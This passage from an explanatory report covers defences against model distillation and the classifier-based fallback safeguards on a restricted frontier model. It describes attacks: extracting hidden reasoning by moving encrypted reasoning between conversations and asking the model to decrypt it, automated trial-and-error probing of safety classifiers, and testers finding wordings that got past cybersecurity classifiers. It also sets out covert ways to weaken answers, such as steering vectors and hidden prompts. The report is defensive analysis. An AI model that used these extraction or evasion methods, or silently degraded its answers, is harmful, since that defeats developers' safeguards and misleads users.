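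The table gives the student's score on 500 MATH problems, followed by averages over tests of maths, programming and conversation. A developer wants both numbers to be low.

| Defence | Student's maths score (%) | Distillation effectiveness | Distillation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
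| 5 per cent wrong replies | 66.6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 15 per cent wrong replies | 65.6 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 30 per cent wrong replies | 66.6 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 512-token limit | 64.4 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

No defence gave strong protection without making replies much worse for users. With 30 per cent of replies wrong, the teacher's maths score fell by 23.5 per cent of its original value and the student's by less than 2 per cent. A customer who gets a wrong reply has only that reply to use, but a student trained on thousands of replies can still learn the right method from the 70 per cent that are correct.

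Heavy paraphrasing made the student slightly better at maths. The paraphraser was another copy of the model the student started from, so it may have put the teacher's solutions into wording that was easier for the student to learn from. The paraphrasing also introduced errors into code, which lowered the teacher's programming score by about a tenth.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly worked, and only on maths. The student's score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, lower than before distillation, probably because it had learned to skip the steps. The teacher's score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. On programming, the student's score rose slightly and the teacher's fell by 7 per cent.

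Removing explanations from replies harms the student model and the customer on the same tasks. Most of the useful content of a maths reply is in its steps, which the student needs to learn how to break a problem down and the customer needs to check the answer or learn the method. Removing the commentary from a working program takes little from either of them, because the code already shows how it solves the problem.

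The figure of 12.6 per cent probably exaggerates the harm to customers, though. Jiang's system removed the steps after the teacher had finished its reply, which shouldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Hartman and colleagues deleted reasoning afterwards, the teacher's accuracy didn't change. Removing the steps in *DistillGuard* may have deleted many final answers or left them in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the damaged answers could also account for some of the student's losses.

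### Why the favourable results look so different

Savani et al. and Jiang both tested distillers who asked each question once and trained on whatever answer they got, so a stronger attacker doesn't explain the gap between their results. One difference is that Jiang's edits don't take into account how a student model learns. There is no particular reason for randomly rewording a solution to harm training, whereas antidistillation sampling selects tokens for the harm they do. Jiang left defences like antidistillation sampling for later work.

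The students also differed. Savani and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a weaker model from a different family than the teacher, which had a lot to learn. Jiang's student belonged to the teacher's family and could already follow instructions, so its score includes ability that no defence could remove. Suppose a student scores 60 before distillation and 68 after distillation without a defence. A defence that prevented all learning would leave the student at 60, giving a distillation effectiveness of 60/68, or 0.88, which looks like weak protection. Jiang's numbers may therefore understate how much some defences reduced learning.

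Jiang tested more thoroughly whether altering the outputs made them less useful to users, covering programming and conversation as well as maths. Savani and colleagues measured only whether the teacher's final answers to maths problems were right, so they would have missed any harm to users from garbled explanations.

### Distillers who adapt

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe distillation as a contest in which the student responds to the defence. Let v(x, y) be the value of reply y to prompt x as training data. The teacher alters its replies to make the average value low, and the student then chooses how much weight to give each reply to make it high:

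minimum over alterations of [ maximum over weightings of average v(x, y) ]

The teacher can't move too far from its normal replies, and the student can use only replies it has received. Allouah and colleagues' adaptive student gives more weight to the traces that seem to help it most, so the garbled ones count for less. It doesn't ask extra questions or rewrite the traces, so a real distiller could probably do better.

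The researchers also derive a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker proxy:

p_released(x) ∝ p_teacher(x)^(1−γ) · p_proxy(x)^γ

This makes a token less likely if the teacher scores it much higher than the proxy does, because such tokens are likely to reflect the teacher's extra skill. The setting γ controls the strength of this effect.

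The table gives accuracy to the nearest per cent. The "passive" student gives every trace equal weight.

| Problems | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
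| | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the passive student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5, but with the adaptive student it lowers both scores by 5. Product-of-Experts does slightly better against the adaptive student and leaves clearer explanations, but it still lowers the teacher's score by about 6 points to lower the student's by 7.

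Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can't be called effective without a threat model, which states what the distiller can do. Theirs has three parts. The query budget is the number of questions the distiller can send, and the data budget is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile covers everything the service lets users control or see. They set no budget for computation on the distiller's own machines, because the developer can't limit it.

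They tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K at five strengths, all of which kept the teacher's accuracy at 70 per cent or higher. When the distiller cleaned up the collected text without sending extra queries, the student did better than before distillation at every strength. This reverses the most striking result in Savani and colleagues' experiments. With at least twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest strengths. If the service also let users write the opening of the model's reply, the student recovered almost fully at all five strengths, given enough queries. Some companies offer that option, but Anthropic removed it from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

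Libon and colleagues propose that developers estimate a distiller's queries with a "matched-utility budget", which allows as many queries as honest users would need for the same prompts. A defence that makes the teacher wrong more often forces customers to repeat their questions, and distillers can do the same on any service that allows this. The experiments used 5,231 prompts. If every attempt had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, a user would need an average of about 1.4 attempts per prompt (1/0.7), or roughly 7,500 queries in total. Some problems are much harder than others, so the real number is larger. With a matched budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher strengths of the defence.

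This makes the shared-output argument stronger than it first appeared. An alteration can hurt a student model more than a reader if both use the first reply they get. But if the alteration is strong enough to make readers ask for another reply, distillers also have a reason to ask again, and they can use the same retries that readers are allowed.

Javaheri and colleagues point out that a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original value. Students trained on the altered traces did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings nearly caught up with the student trained on normal traces and did better than a student that skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage to student performance,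 but it also made the teacher too inaccurate for anyone to use.

Their explanation is that distillation increases the range of problems a student model can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then trains it to solve them reliably. A flawed trace can still show the student an approach that sometimes works.

This also weakens a defence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already use, which is to hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini contained enough information to approximate the missing reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on these approximations did about as well as those trained on the full traces. These students had at most 3 billion weights and worked only on maths, so the result may not carry over to much larger models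 or other tasks.

Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for refusing a whole subject, because a refusal leaves nothing to reconstruct. They cite a report that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity queries stopped an attempt to copy its hacking skills. Such refusals also deny answers to customers with legitimate security questions, but the developer may accept that loss in one dangerous subject.

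### Linking replies across accounts

Distillers often spread their questions over many accounts to avoid detection. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that exploits this without changing the quality of any reply. A model's reply depends on the prompt and on random numbers, which are normally fresh each time. The method instead sets these numbers based on the prompt's meaning and how many times that account has asked something similar.

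Within one account, each new request gets different random numbers, so the replies are exactly as varied and as good as usual. But if 50 accounts each ask a similar question for the first time, they all get the same random numbers, and their replies tend to be similar. The distiller pays for 50 replies but learns much less from them than from 50 independent ones.

In the simplest case, with no prompts, the accounts get identical replies. If K accounts each collect T replies, the bound on the gap between the student's performance in training and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts and 100 replies each, the distiller has 5,000 replies but only 100 different ones, and the bound is about seven times (√50) as large as it would be if all 5,000 were different. With real prompts, how much the distiller loses depends on how many different questions the task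 allows. Students distilled under this method did worse at image generation, maths and programming.

This is a counterexample to the claim that whatever harms the student must also harm the customer. But it mainly works against distillers who ask similar questions from several accounts. It would hinder a distiller with a large stock of different questions much less, and would not hinder one who used a single account. Diao and colleagues assume that the developer would notice a single account asking so many questions. The method could also harm honest users who compare replies from separate accounts, for example to get a second opinion.

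*Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) proposes altering replies only for users the developer judges illegitimate. The method changes the style of the reasoning while keeping it similar to human thinking and free of nonsense tokens. It builds on evidence that distilled models gain much of their reasoning ability by copying style. Legitimate customers would get normal replies unless the developer mistook them for distillers.

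## Restricting only the accounts suspected of copying

A developer that alters replies for everyone has to keep the changes mild, because paying customers read those replies too. If it could identify the distillers' accounts, it could treat them much more harshly and leave everyone else's replies alone. It could ban the accounts, block some of their requests, alter the answers, or use a fallback, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

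### What gives distillers away

The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Across all three campaigns, the average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an honest company's software could easily send in a day, so heavy use of a single account was weak evidence of copying.

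Links between accounts revealed more. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. The technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

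The prompts often looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any customer might write. Such a request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Other prompts were odd even on their own, such as DeepSeek's request that Claude imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step.

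The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags, so the prompts were easy to recognise once Anthropic knew what to look for. The accounts were harder to connect, since one pool of nearly 5,000 used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made the traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

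OpenAI has faced distillers who barely used each account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first noticed a little activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

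A limit on requests per account would not have caught these users. They all copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. Few honest users would have reason to do that, so the content of their prompts was much better evidence than the number of prompts.

OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, gave no technical evidence. Anthropic at least listed the kinds of evidence behind its attributions. But which company is behind an account matters less to the decision to ban it than whether its owner is copying the model.

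### Tying reasoning to its conversation

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the bug that let users decrypt reasoning in a different conversation. A fix like that works against distillers the company hasn't identified, including those whose accounts look normal.

Anthropic has gone further in this direction. Developers connect their own software to Claude through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving replies. Claude returns its reasoning along with its replies, in encrypted "thinking blocks" that Claude can read but the developer can't. For each new turn, the developer's software sends these blocks back with the earlier messages, the system prompt and the list of tools Claude may use, so that Claude has the whole context. A distiller could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt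 the reasoning and print it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check against this. The API verifies that each returned block comes with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and rejects the request with an error if any of these have changed. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning.

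The check doesn't require judging who is a distiller, but it also blocks legitimate software that edits conversations. Suppose a coding assistant has exchanged 40 messages with Claude and the conversation is getting too long. The assistant replaces the first 30 messages with a summary, a common practice called compaction. Claude produced the reasoning block attached to message 35 when the full text was still there, so the block no longer matches the conversation and the next request fails.

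According to Anthropic, compaction is probably the most common reason developers have to change their software. Programs that insert reminders into earlier parts of a conversation or change the available tools midway may need changes too. Anthropic offers its own compaction feature and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both in beta. It advises against removing the blocks as a permanent solution, because that can make Claude write many more tokens. Users of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code and Claude.ai, don't have to change anything.

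At first, Anthropic used the age of an account as a rough measure of suspicion. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check covers only API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. A start-up that joined on 1 September might have had to rewrite its software while a competitor with an older account did not. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. That treats customers equally and gives distillers less reason to buy or steal old accounts, but it also inconveniences developers whom nobody suspected.

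A second check stops an account from using thinking blocks that another account created, unless the two are linked, for example through the same parent organisation. It covers Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. This prevents a distiller from simply carrying its collected conversations to a new account after a ban, and prevents someone who shares a transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning. The check has little effect on honest users, though someone who changes accounts during a Claude Code session gets a slower next response that uses more tokens.

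### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract, which Anthropic said was now 10 to 100 times lower.

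This is a large improvement if the estimate is right, but it covers only reasoning, and distillers can still collect ordinary answers. Undetected extraction is also hard to count, so if some distillers found a method that Anthropic didn't recognise, the fall would look larger than it was.

OpenAI measured its progress with simulated attacks and published the results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), the company used six attacking models, and their success rate at extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

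These percentages can't show which company has the better defence. OpenAI's are success rates in a test, while Anthropic's is an estimate of how much less data real distillers obtained.

A low average success rate can also mislead, because distillers can find the attacks that work and repeat them. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If 0.2 per cent of 12,000 techniques worked, a distiller would have 24. The company would need to notice the experiment and block those techniques before the campaign grew.

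OpenAI handles edited conversations much as Anthropic does, but with a different default. If a user changes an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed it, whereas Anthropic's returns an error unless the developer has asked for that reasoning to be dropped. OpenAI's default keeps the customer's software running, but a developer could miss the change and not know why the model had become less consistent. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the text its models send to outside tools, because a model could leak its reasoning there.

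The companies and academic researchers disagree somewhat about how much these measures matter. In OpenAI's experiment, student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues had found that student models trained on reconstructed reasoning caught up after reinforcement learning.

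The results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's student models apparently learned from the summaries without any attempt to reconstruct the missing steps, and received only light reinforcement learning. Hiding the exact reasoning probably makes distillation harder, but a determined distiller could recover some of the lost performance through extra training. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering whole batches of requests might work better than those for individual replies.

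The companies have a reason to protect reasoning on every subject, not only dangerous ones. In Anthropic's research, distillation from a frontier model could help another model reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Blocking only dangerous questions would not prevent this.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an AI agent works for hours without supervision, the first sign that it has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, and a customer who can't read it may notice only after the agent has done some damage. A summary presumably includes some of those signs, but the customer has to trust that it includes the important ones. This problem affects all customers, including those the company has no reason to suspect.

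### How many flags would be right

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common distillers are as well as on its false-positive rate. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new defences have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but doesn't say whether this is a share of requests, conversations or accounts.

If the false-positive rate is measured per account, fewer than one honest customer in 1,000 is ever affected by the defences, but if it is measured per request, a company that sends 1,000 requests a day could expect up to one wrong flag daily.

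Suppose it means requests, and take some invented numbers. Out of a million requests, 100 come from distillers. The detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

distillers' requests flagged = 0.95 × 100 = 95

legitimate requests flagged = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent

More than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, even though the detector wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. The next table keeps the same invented error rates and changes only the number of requests from distillers.

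| Distillers' requests per million | Distillers' requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91 |

During a campaign as large as Alibaba's, most of the requests a detector flags might well come from distillers. If the defences then drove most distillers away, the detector would still flag about as many legitimate requests as before, and those would make up most of its flags. A company would have to keep adjusting its detector or its response as the attacks declined.

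For comparison, Anthropic has published error rates for a general misuse detector. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones.

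If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, these rates would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. The flags would be far too unreliable for automatic bans, but they could still help decide which conversations people should review, and Claude's assessment includes a priority score for that purpose.

A company can make fewer mistakes by waiting for several flags before it restricts an account. With the invented error rates above, 500 requests would produce an average of 0.5 wrong flags for an honest account and 475 correct flags for a distiller's account. A rule that required ten flags would almost never affect the honest account if the errors were random.

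However, they are unlikely to be random. An honest company that asks for thousands of worked solutions, perhaps to test its own product, could look like a distiller every time. The rule would also miss accounts like those in OpenAI's July campaign, which sent about four suspicious prompts each over the two days. To catch them, the company has to combine evidence from many accounts, so it needs to be confident that the accounts belong together.

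### Altered answers and honest suspects

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They recommended that AI companies improve detection, "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillation attempts, and share intelligence with cloud providers and other AI companies.

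To detect copying, the agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, business-sized traffic, and subscriptions with unusual amounts of use. Subscriptions might show unusual use because, according to the advisory, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. But a start-up that launches a popular app could also go from no use to heavy use in a day, so these signals are good reasons to investigate an account but much weaker reasons to punish it.

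The case for altering answers instead of banning accounts is that banned distillers know they have been caught and can move to another account, as Alibaba did. Distillers who don't notice that their answers have been altered keep spending money on less useful data.

But the agencies also report that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks them. An alteration subtle enough to pass those checks may not harm the student model enough to be worthwhile. When Jiang replaced 30 per cent of a teacher model's replies with plausible but wrong ones, the student's maths score hardly changed.

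An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would be much less likely to notice altered answers than a lost account or an error message, and so less likely to complain. They might put subtly wrong code into a product. With fewer complaints, the AI company would also find it harder to learn how often its detector was wrong. An alteration that can make answers wrong should therefore require stronger evidence than a block the user can see. Changes to style alone, such as those *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes, would be less risky for a customer under false suspicion.

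Bans can also affect innocent accounts that are linked to guilty ones. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that when OpenAI identifies one account, it bans the entire network of linked accounts at once. This is a sensible response to distillers who keep thousands of accounts in reserve, but it is fair only if the links are strong, since unrelated people can share a network address or buy access from the same reseller.

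One account can also serve many people. Anthropic found a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was using Claude to write a grant application for virus research. It also found that some Chinese laboratories had secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and collected the replies for training, so those users were taking part in distillation without knowing it.

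The clearest case of an innocent suspect is a company whose API key, the credential its software uses to reach the model, has been stolen. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen keys. If the thief uses the key for distillation, even a perfect detector would flag the company's account. A ban would cut off the company as well as the thief. Altering the replies could be worse, because they would also reach the company's own software. Replacing the key would stop the thief and let the company keep working, but the AI company would first have to recognise that two parties were using the account.

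Some customers may have permission to distill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Both involve collecting a model's outputs to train another model, so the prompts may look the same. The AI company has to check what it has allowed the customer to do, because it can't learn that from the prompts.

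Stricter identity checks would give companies better evidence before they had to judge anyone's behaviour, but would also make opening an account slower and more intrusive for honest people. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to access. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for the types of account that fraudsters exploited most, so students, researchers and founders face more checks because other people have pretended to be them.

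## Giving restricted users a weaker model, openly or silently

A weaker answer does less harm than a ban to honest users who are flagged by mistake, such as a customer who appears to be distilling the model or a biologist whose question looks like an attacker's. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore sent flagged requests to an older model and told the user. For requests about building frontier AI models, it weakened the answers without telling the user, but dropped that policy two days later.

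### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, the two have the same weights. The difference is a set of classifiers that determine which requests Fable 5 may answer.

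In its launch post, Anthropic said the classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead of Fable. For cybersecurity, a small probe first reads Fable's activations on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation.

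The biology classifier covers much more than Anthropic's earlier ones, which blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model for most requests about biology and chemistry. One of Anthropic's tests helps to explain why. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a microbiologist beat every pair with a plant pathologist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Six pairs are too few to measure the effect well, but a model that can make up for a missing specialist is useful to both biosecurity laboratories and weapons programmes.

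Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That is an average over all users, so a virologist might see it every day even if a web developer never does. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page updated since the release of Fable 5.2, advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

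Anthropic concedes that if a sophisticated, well-resourced state tried hard to gain access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology capabilities, it could have a significant chance of succeeding, for instance by stealing the weights, which the classifiers don't protect.

### What happens to a flagged request

When a request is flagged, Claude's apps switch models automatically, show the user a notice, and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, so one flagged question can also weaken the answers to later, harmless questions. Switching back may not help, because the flagged question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request.

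The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user who asks for a summary of a security report could trigger fallback through a passage they have never seen.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API switches models only if the developer has set that up. Otherwise, the developer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm". The developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one. If a classifier stops an answer while the software is displaying text as it arrives, the fallback model continues from the text already written. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic tries to send requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model.

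The fallback model now depends on the subject. Requests about biology and frontier model development fall back to Opus 5, a newer model, while those about offensive cybersecurity still fall back to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which also send requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5's do, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training.

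Attempts to extract the model's reasoning now get no fallback. This restriction can also affect ordinary software, because a template that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer may look like an extraction attempt.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, requests that the model refused before writing anything were free at launch. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, to make large-scale probing of the classifiers more expensive. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly refused request containing 500,000 tokens of code would cost $5.

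Anthropic justifies the charge by saying its classifiers make few mistakes in these categories. The help page says these categories have the lowest false-positive *rates*, while the developer page refers to low *volumes* of false positives. A low volume doesn't imply a low rate. Few people ask about designing AI chips, so a classifier could wrongly flag a large share of their requests and still make few errors.

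### How much weaker the fallback model is

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards on four sets of hacking tasks and compared it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos Preview, the restricted model it had released in April. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 78.1 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
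| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model found at least a crash | 61.5 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which it gained at least some control over what is written to memory | 18.2 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| ExploitBench | Steps completed towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40 | 69 | 78 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 8.8 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

The two models perform similarly at reproducing a flaw from a description, but Mythos 5 is much better at turning a flaw into a working attack, succeeding ten times as often on Firefox. Fallback therefore mainly withholds the ability to write exploits, and the public still gets a model that is good at finding bugs.

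The table has no separate scores for Fable 5. Anthropic judged its performance to be nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300, and the full model handled the turns before the flag. Those turns probably contributed little, since Fable 5 made no progress in separate tests where the classifiers blocked it instead of switching to Opus. But nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

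Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a wording that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, though not a complete long task. In a public contest against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks. Contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so the institute's results are a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

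### Weakening answers without notice

The launch post omitted a fourth restricted area, "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic described safeguards against it in the original system card, giving as examples AI chip design, pretraining pipelines, and systems that spread training over many machines. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests, and users would not know that a safeguard had been applied. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

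The passage listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Anthropic didn't publish details of any of them, but the general techniques are well known.

**Prompt modification** changes the text the model receives. The developer's software could add a hidden instruction to give only general advice about training systems. This takes almost no effort, but the model might reveal the instruction if the user asked what was in its prompt.

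**Steering vectors** change the model's activations while it is writing. To make one, a developer runs the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and novice answers to the same engineering questions, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the average for the expert answers from the average for the novice ones gives a list of numbers, v. When a classifier flags a request, the software adds a multiple of v at that layer:

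h′ = h + c · v

Here h is the layer's normal output and c sets the strength. If one number in the activations averages 0.2 on expert answers and 0.8 on novice ones, its entry in v is 0.6, and with c = 0.5 the software adds 0.3 to it for every token. The CUT unlearning method used a similar difference between novice and expert, but as a target for changing the weights. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends as soon as the software stops adding v. If c is too large, the text becomes incoherent, which would reveal the weakening.

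**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** includes methods such as the LoRA adapters in Locket. A developer could train an adapter to imitate a weaker model on questions about training systems and attach it only to flagged requests. This method needs training examples but allows closer control over which skills get worse.

All three methods suppress an ability for one request at a time, and the user still gets an answer under the name Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of requests, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. It described the target as narrow and expected no effect on most coding work. The estimate does not show how many requests the safeguards would affect by mistake.

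Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Dent (2026) remarked in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the policy looked bad for a company that prides itself on working closely with academics. On 11 June, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. It called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

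### The case for silence

Anthropic restricted this work because Fable 5 might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but such terms mainly restrain companies that intend to obey them. These are reasons to withhold the help, but not to do so silently, since openly switching users to a weaker model withholds it too.

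The argument for switching models silently is that a notice gives attackers useful feedback. Many automated jailbreaks work by trial and error. A program sends a prompt, checks whether the classifier flags it, changes the wording slightly, and keeps the versions that come closest to getting through. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a method of this kind against Anthropic's classifiers. A notice that the model has switched reveals that the prompt was flagged. If the only sign is a slightly worse answer, the program has to judge the answer's quality, which is slower and less reliable.

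Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how much silently weakening a model would hinder a rival laboratory. One predicted that Chinese laboratories would need only a few hours to work out the pattern, and would then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full model's work on AI research would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

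The reply is less convincing for this subject than it would be for most. Much of the work in question involves making code faster, and a laboratory can time the code it gets back. It can therefore tell whether rewording the request produces faster code, even without knowing how good the unweakened answer would have been. Silence would probably have made the safeguard harder to get round, but not impossible. The post also asks why, if silence is so much more robust, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

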